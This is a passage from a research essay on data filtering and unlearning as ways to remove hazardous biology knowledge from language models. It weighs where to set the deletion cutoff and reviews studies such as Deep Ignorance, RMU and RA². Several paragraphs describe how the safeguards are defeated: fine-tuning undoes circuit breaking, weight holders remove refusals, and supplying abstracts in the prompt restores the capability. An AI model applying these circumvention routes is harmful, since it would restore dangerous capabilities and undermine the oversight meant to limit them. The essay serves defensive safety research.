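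The experiment used trivia facts grouped by topic, so it did not test harmless documents in a hazardous forget set. UPCORE might still remove a few textbooks from among many specialist papers, since the textbooks would be outliers. In the 50-document set from the invented corpus, however, most of the documents are textbooks. An outlier detector could then remove the ten hazardous papers, and the model would unlearn the chemistry in the textbooks instead.

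### Questions that mix forgotten and retained subjects

Even a forget set of specialist texts can damage harmless abilities in ways that ordinary benchmarks miss. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built *BLUR*, a benchmark whose test questions combine hazardous and harmless content. In one test, they placed a question derived from WMDP before an ordinary college-level question. For a model unlearned with NPO, this reduced its output's overlap with the original model's answer to the ordinary question from 0.19 to 0.06. They don't report this score for the original model, so part of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once.

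Another, cleaner test in BLUR replaces one wrong option in an MMLU question with a term that is common in the forget set, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO still performed well, but accuracy with RMU fell from 61% to 50%.

*RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect. After RMU, a model answered 56.4% of MMLU questions correctly, but only 29.4% when a WMDP question came first, which is close to guessing. In one example, the model named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered the same question with gibberish after a preface about biosecurity.

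RA² also changes activations on the forget set, but moves them towards nearby retain-set activations instead of a random point. It scored 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% with the WMDP question first. At least half of RMU's loss on the mixed questions therefore comes from where it moves the activations, not from the longer prompt.

Together with Pal and colleagues' keyword result, this suggests how a textbook in the forget set could do harm. If RMU learns to disrupt any text that contains the forget set's characteristic words, a textbook would add "cell", "protein" and "acid" to those words. The model could then fail harmless questions even without a biosecurity preface. This is an inference, since both studies used specialist texts as forget sets.

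Researchers could easily test whether unlearning tolerates missing hazardous papers but not added harmless ones. They could replace 10%, 25% and 50% of the WMDP biosecurity papers with general biology papers, and build comparison sets that leave out the same shares without replacing them. They would train a model to unlearn each set until it reached the same WMDP accuracy, then measure its ability in ordinary biology. If unlearning does tolerate missing papers but not harmless ones, only the sets with general papers should cause extra damage to that ability.

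### Moving textbooks to the retain set

Until someone runs that test, it is safer to cut the ranking higher up for unlearning than for deletion, and to read the documents above the cut. Li and colleagues' distinction between general science and detailed weapons knowledge is a reasonable rule for deciding which of those documents to leave out of the forget set.

The ranking is still useful for choosing textbooks to add to the retain set. The textbooks near the top are the harmless documents most closely tied to the hazardous capability, so unlearning probably puts their content at the most risk. Adding them makes the retain loss protect that content directly. It would also slow forgetting where the two subjects overlap, and a developer would first have to remove any hazardous passages from the textbooks.

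Training with a retain set close to the forget set seems feasible. *RapidUn* (2025), which uses influence estimates to weight unlearning updates, raised the average similarity between the two sets from 0.20 to 0.75 in one test. With this change, perplexity on clean text rose from 45.2 to 48.5 for the baseline method and from 44.4 to 45.1 for RapidUn. But the test used a planted trigger instead of hazardous knowledge, and perplexity on clean text is a weak measure of damage to a neighbouring subject.

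A developer can also choose which tokens within each document the model should forget, using PINT, a method that Shkabrii and colleagues propose. PINT reduces the statistical dependence between those tokens and the activations from which the model predicts them, without forcing all the activations to one point. Across eight settings, including hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it had the best average trade-off between forgetting and retained ability. For a textbook with one dangerous page, the developer could mark only the tokens on that page and put the other chapters in the retain set.

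## The hazard left below the cutoff, and how to weigh it

After a developer deletes or unlearns a forget set, the remaining hazard can come from hazardous documents that the ranking placed too low, other copies of the deleted material, general knowledge that lets a capable model work out the rest, or information that someone supplies when using the model. Whether a lower cutoff would help depends on which of these is the source.

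### Where residual hazard comes from

A hazardous document can rank too low because the model had already learned it well, or because a small model did the scoring and missed a text in another language. Lowering the cutoff to reach the document also deletes everything ranked above it. If one of the specialist papers in the invented corpus were at rank 300, the developer would have to delete 40 textbooks, 200 introductory texts and 45 code files along with it. A classifier that judges content could find the paper without deleting the harmless documents.

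Redundant copies include paraphrases, translations and review articles as well as exact duplicates. Because copies mask one another's influence, all of them can rank low. Searching the corpus for text that resembles the deleted documents is a better remedy than lowering the cutoff.

General knowledge is harder to deal with, because a model that knows a lot of laboratory science may be able to infer part of what the deleted papers stated. To prevent this by deletion, a developer would have to delete textbooks. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", describes a similar problem with what it calls derived capabilities. If a model learned to reason from a set of mathematical solutions, stopping it from answering those problems doesn't remove its ability to solve other hard problems.

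No cutoff can remove information that exists outside the model. A user can paste a paper into the prompt or let the model search the web, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them. A cutoff far down the ranking might still make the model worse at using that information.

A developer can see which source matters most by searching the remaining corpus for answers to the hazardous questions that the retrained model still gets right. If the answers are there, the ranking missed some documents or copies. If not, the model is probably inferring the answers or exploiting the test's format. Putting specialist papers in the prompt, as proposed for the contrastive score, would show how much a user could add to the model's hazardous capability.

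### The two filters in Deep Ignorance

The most detailed evidence on residual hazard comes from *Deep Ignorance*, which uses the WMDP biosecurity questions as its proxy. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific papers and instruction-following data. They used keywords and a classifier, not influence, to choose which documents to delete.

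To build the keyword blocklist, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers. The blocklist contains 6,178 of those terms, which either appeared mainly in such papers or had at least 40% of their occurrences there. It flags any document that contains two or more of them.

The strong filter deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter does the same in the first stage, but in the final stage it deletes only the flagged documents that a classifier scores above a low threshold, which removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science in the training data similar.

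They also trained models that used the classifier in the first stage. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Options hidden" means the model scores each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

| First stage | Final stage | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
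| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when the options were hidden, but kept 50% to 65% of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when they were shown. Test-taking skill could explain part of this difference, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP biosecurity test. The researchers removed the questions that three other models could all answer without seeing the question, but subtler clues may remain.

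They saw no net loss of ability outside biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately, and describe the filters' effects on general performance, including on this test, as minor. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology test because those subjects overlap with WMDP. Of the harmless fields, a biosecurity filter would probably damage these two the most.

### What deleting harmless biology achieved

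Much of what these filters deleted was harmless. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged had any. Even the weak filter deleted a paper on Crohn's disease, a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an article about a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short.

The researchers also released a model trained with a much higher classifier threshold, 0.5, in both stages. That filter deleted only 0.94% of the first-stage documents, so the classifier rated about 89% (some 31 million) of the documents that the blocklist alone would delete as more likely harmless than not.

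In the table, accuracy averaged over both WMDP formats and both first-stage filters was 30.4% whether the final stage used the blocklist alone or added the classifier. MMLU accuracy was 43.2% with the blocklist alone and 44.4% with the classifier added. Deleting the flagged documents that the classifier had approved therefore did not measurably reduce proxy knowledge, and may have lowered general knowledge by about a point. With only four filtered models, a one-point difference could be chance. The replacement documents could also explain it, since they gave the weak filter's model more science to learn from.

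This is good evidence against deleting harmless documents merely because they contain the vocabulary of virology. It is much weaker evidence about deleting prerequisites. The blocklist avoids terms common in general text, so many introductory chapters probably passed both filters. An influence ranking might put those chapters near the top, and *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show what would happen if a developer deleted them.

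### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. All the models improved on the biosecurity questions, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered one. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes a hazardous subject. A little fine-tuning on the same papers undid that protection, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models.

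This resistance is strong compared with other safeguards but weak in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had the data could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computation. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that data will be the larger obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the filtered model's weights in a way that took little computation and left its answers unchanged let it learn the training questions about as fast as the unfiltered model, although a gap remained on new questions.

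A developer who wants more resistance can add gradient ascent instead of deleting more documents. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained on a filtered corpus and added gradient ascent on medicine, their proxy for the unwanted subject. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

Filtering gave almost no protection against information in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of WMDP papers with the help of a language model. The filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts, but with them they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking prevented this improvement, but no combination of defences held up when a model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

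### The case for a deep cut

The argument for deleting prerequisites starts from the severity of the harm, but severity alone can't determine where to cut. A biological attack could kill a great many people, and a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. This justifies giving up a lot of harmless capability for a real reduction in hazard. It doesn't show that deleting textbooks would reduce the hazard, however, and if severity were enough to justify a deletion, a large enough harm would justify deleting the entire corpus.

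The argument also assumes that a model without the prerequisites would be much less dangerous. Some of the protein experiments support this. Maiwald and colleagues took their largest filtered model, which had seen no viral proteins or close relatives of them, and fine-tuned it on harmless data, measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning.

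Other results suggest that specialist data matters more. In the same study, removing some families of viruses had little general effect on the model's knowledge of the others. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models to restore the lost biology, the model trained without biology articles needed 85 million tokens of biology. The model trained without three neighbouring fields as well (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment) needed 92 million, only 8% more.

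Supporters of a deep cut can also point out that over-filtering has done little harm in tests so far. EleutherAI's researchers write in their web article on *Deep Ignorance* that deleting about 10% of the data had little effect, which moved them towards seeing underfiltering as the more common concern. The harm may stay small in larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them widened with size on the removed subjects but stayed small on the rest.

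However, these tests mostly measured capabilities far from the hazard. Researchers have found little damage from over-filtering so far, but they have done the least testing in the fields where the damage would be greatest.

### The case for a shallow cut

Introductory material is public, so anyone can give it back to the model. The open-book results make this a serious objection to deep cuts, but not a decisive one. Each abstract contained the answer to the question, and the filtered models had kept their general biology knowledge. A model that had never learned what a protein is might make little use of the same abstract. Even with the abstracts, the filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this may be because the best performance combines learned knowledge with information in the prompt.

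An attacker could also supply textbooks by fine-tuning the model on them. That would take far more text than one abstract, but textbooks are much easier to obtain than specialist hazardous papers. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would involve deleting introductory biology, then measuring how well the model uses a specialist paper and how much fine-tuning on textbooks it takes to restore that ability.

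Medicine and defence need the same knowledge, which is the objection with the clearest practical consequence. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacturing, which overlaps with developing biological weapons. A model without the shared knowledge would be less useful to people trying to prevent or treat an outbreak.

The hazardous knowledge that remains may also help a model refuse well. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes marking hazardous sentences with a special token during continued pretraining instead of deleting them. It reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more of the hazardous subject. This favours a shallow cut if the refusals hold, but users who have the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

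A developer can avoid part of this conflict by giving different users different capabilities. Roland and colleagues add a small module to the model for each dual-use subject and direct most of what the model learns about that subject into that module. A developer could then, for example, switch the virology module off for the public and on for approved researchers. With the module off, the model behaved much like one trained on filtered data and resisted fine-tuning about as well. When some of the hazardous training data was unlabeled, switching off the module removed the capability far better than filtering did, so this method may also help with hazardous documents that a ranking misses.

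The last argument for a shallow cut is that tests on small models may understate the loss. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* answers 45% of MMLU questions correctly, so it has little research ability to lose. The trend that Roland and colleagues found is reassuring about distant subjects, but less so about advanced medicine, which a larger model might be able to practise only if it had learned the deleted material.

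### A rule for the next documents

Both sides could accept the same rule: keep lowering the cutoff until the hazard removed by the next documents is worth less than the capability lost. Suppose deleting the next batch and retraining lowers the hazardous capability by ΔH and harmless capability by ΔC. Let m be the expected harm from one unit of hazardous capability and b the benefit from one unit of harmless capability. The developer should delete the batch if

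m × ΔH > b × ΔC

This is the same as requiring ΔH/ΔC to exceed b/m. If influence scores measured these effects accurately, b/m would be the weight w in the contrastive score.

Not all of the removed hazard stays removed, and not all of the lost capability stays lost. Let s be the share of ΔH that attackers can restore with prompts or fine-tuning, and t the share of ΔC that legitimate users can get back, for example from a restricted version of the model. The rule becomes

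(1 − s) × m × ΔH > (1 − t) × b × ΔC

Suppose influence in the invented corpus equals capability, and m and b are both 1. Each textbook has a hazard influence of 0.5 and a control influence of 0.3, so the developer should delete it if neither loss can be restored. If attackers can restore half of the hazard, the left side falls to 0.25 and the developer should keep the textbook. If legitimate users can also restore 60% of their loss, the right side falls to 0.12 and the developer should again delete it. A specialist paper, with a hazard influence of 2.0 and a control influence of 0.1, should be deleted in all three cases. Disagreements about how easily people can restore knowledge therefore matter much more for textbooks than for specialist papers.

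Stopping at the first batch that fails the test can be a mistake, because deleting redundant documents may bring no benefit until the last of them is gone. It is safer to compare the total effects of each cutoff and choose the one whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks.

### Quantities nobody has measured

The sweep described earlier would measure ΔH and ΔC, at least for one model and one set of tests, but nobody appears to have run it.

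The harm per unit, m, is much harder to estimate. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links scores like theirs to biological risk, and nobody knows how many attacks a ten-point fall on WMDP would prevent. m also depends on what else an attacker could use, including other models. The benefit b is somewhat easier to estimate for a particular use, such as helping a hospital laboratory, than for a general-purpose model.

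As for s, the fine-tuning and open-book tests measure how easily someone can restore specialist knowledge to a model that already knows general biology, but not how easily someone can restore general biology itself. *Deep Ignorance* adds that nobody understands well how the effort of building a hazardous dataset relates to the dataset's effect in fine-tuning.

A developer can still calculate how large m would have to be to justify each deletion. If we ignore restoration, deleting a specialist paper in the invented corpus is worthwhile when m is more than 0.05b. The break-even point is 0.6b for a textbook and 1.2b for an introductory text. People whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold could then agree on the papers and see that they disagree about the textbooks. Part of that disagreement is not empirical because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, someone has to decide whether forgetting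 how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry too.

### Open and closed weights

With open weights, m is higher because users can remove refusals, nobody monitors what they do, and the release is permanent. But s is higher too, because attackers can fine-tune as much as they like. For specialist papers, the higher m probably matters more, since the data needed to restore what they teach is scarce, so a thorough search for hazardous documents and their paraphrases is more worthwhile. For textbooks, which anyone can obtain, the higher s may cancel much of the benefit of deleting them.

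When the weights are closed, refusals and monitoring lower m, and the developer controls who can fine-tune. A shallow cut is therefore easier to defend when everyone uses the same model. If the developer also offers a restricted version, t rises, and a deeper cut in the public version sacrifices less. Rathi and Radford suggest this arrangement, and argue that a developer could make the restricted version by training the dual-use material back in rather than starting from scratch. The *Deep Ignorance* web article suggests giving trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use documents instead. That would work only if the public model kept enough general science to use them, which is a reason to leave textbooks out of the forget set.
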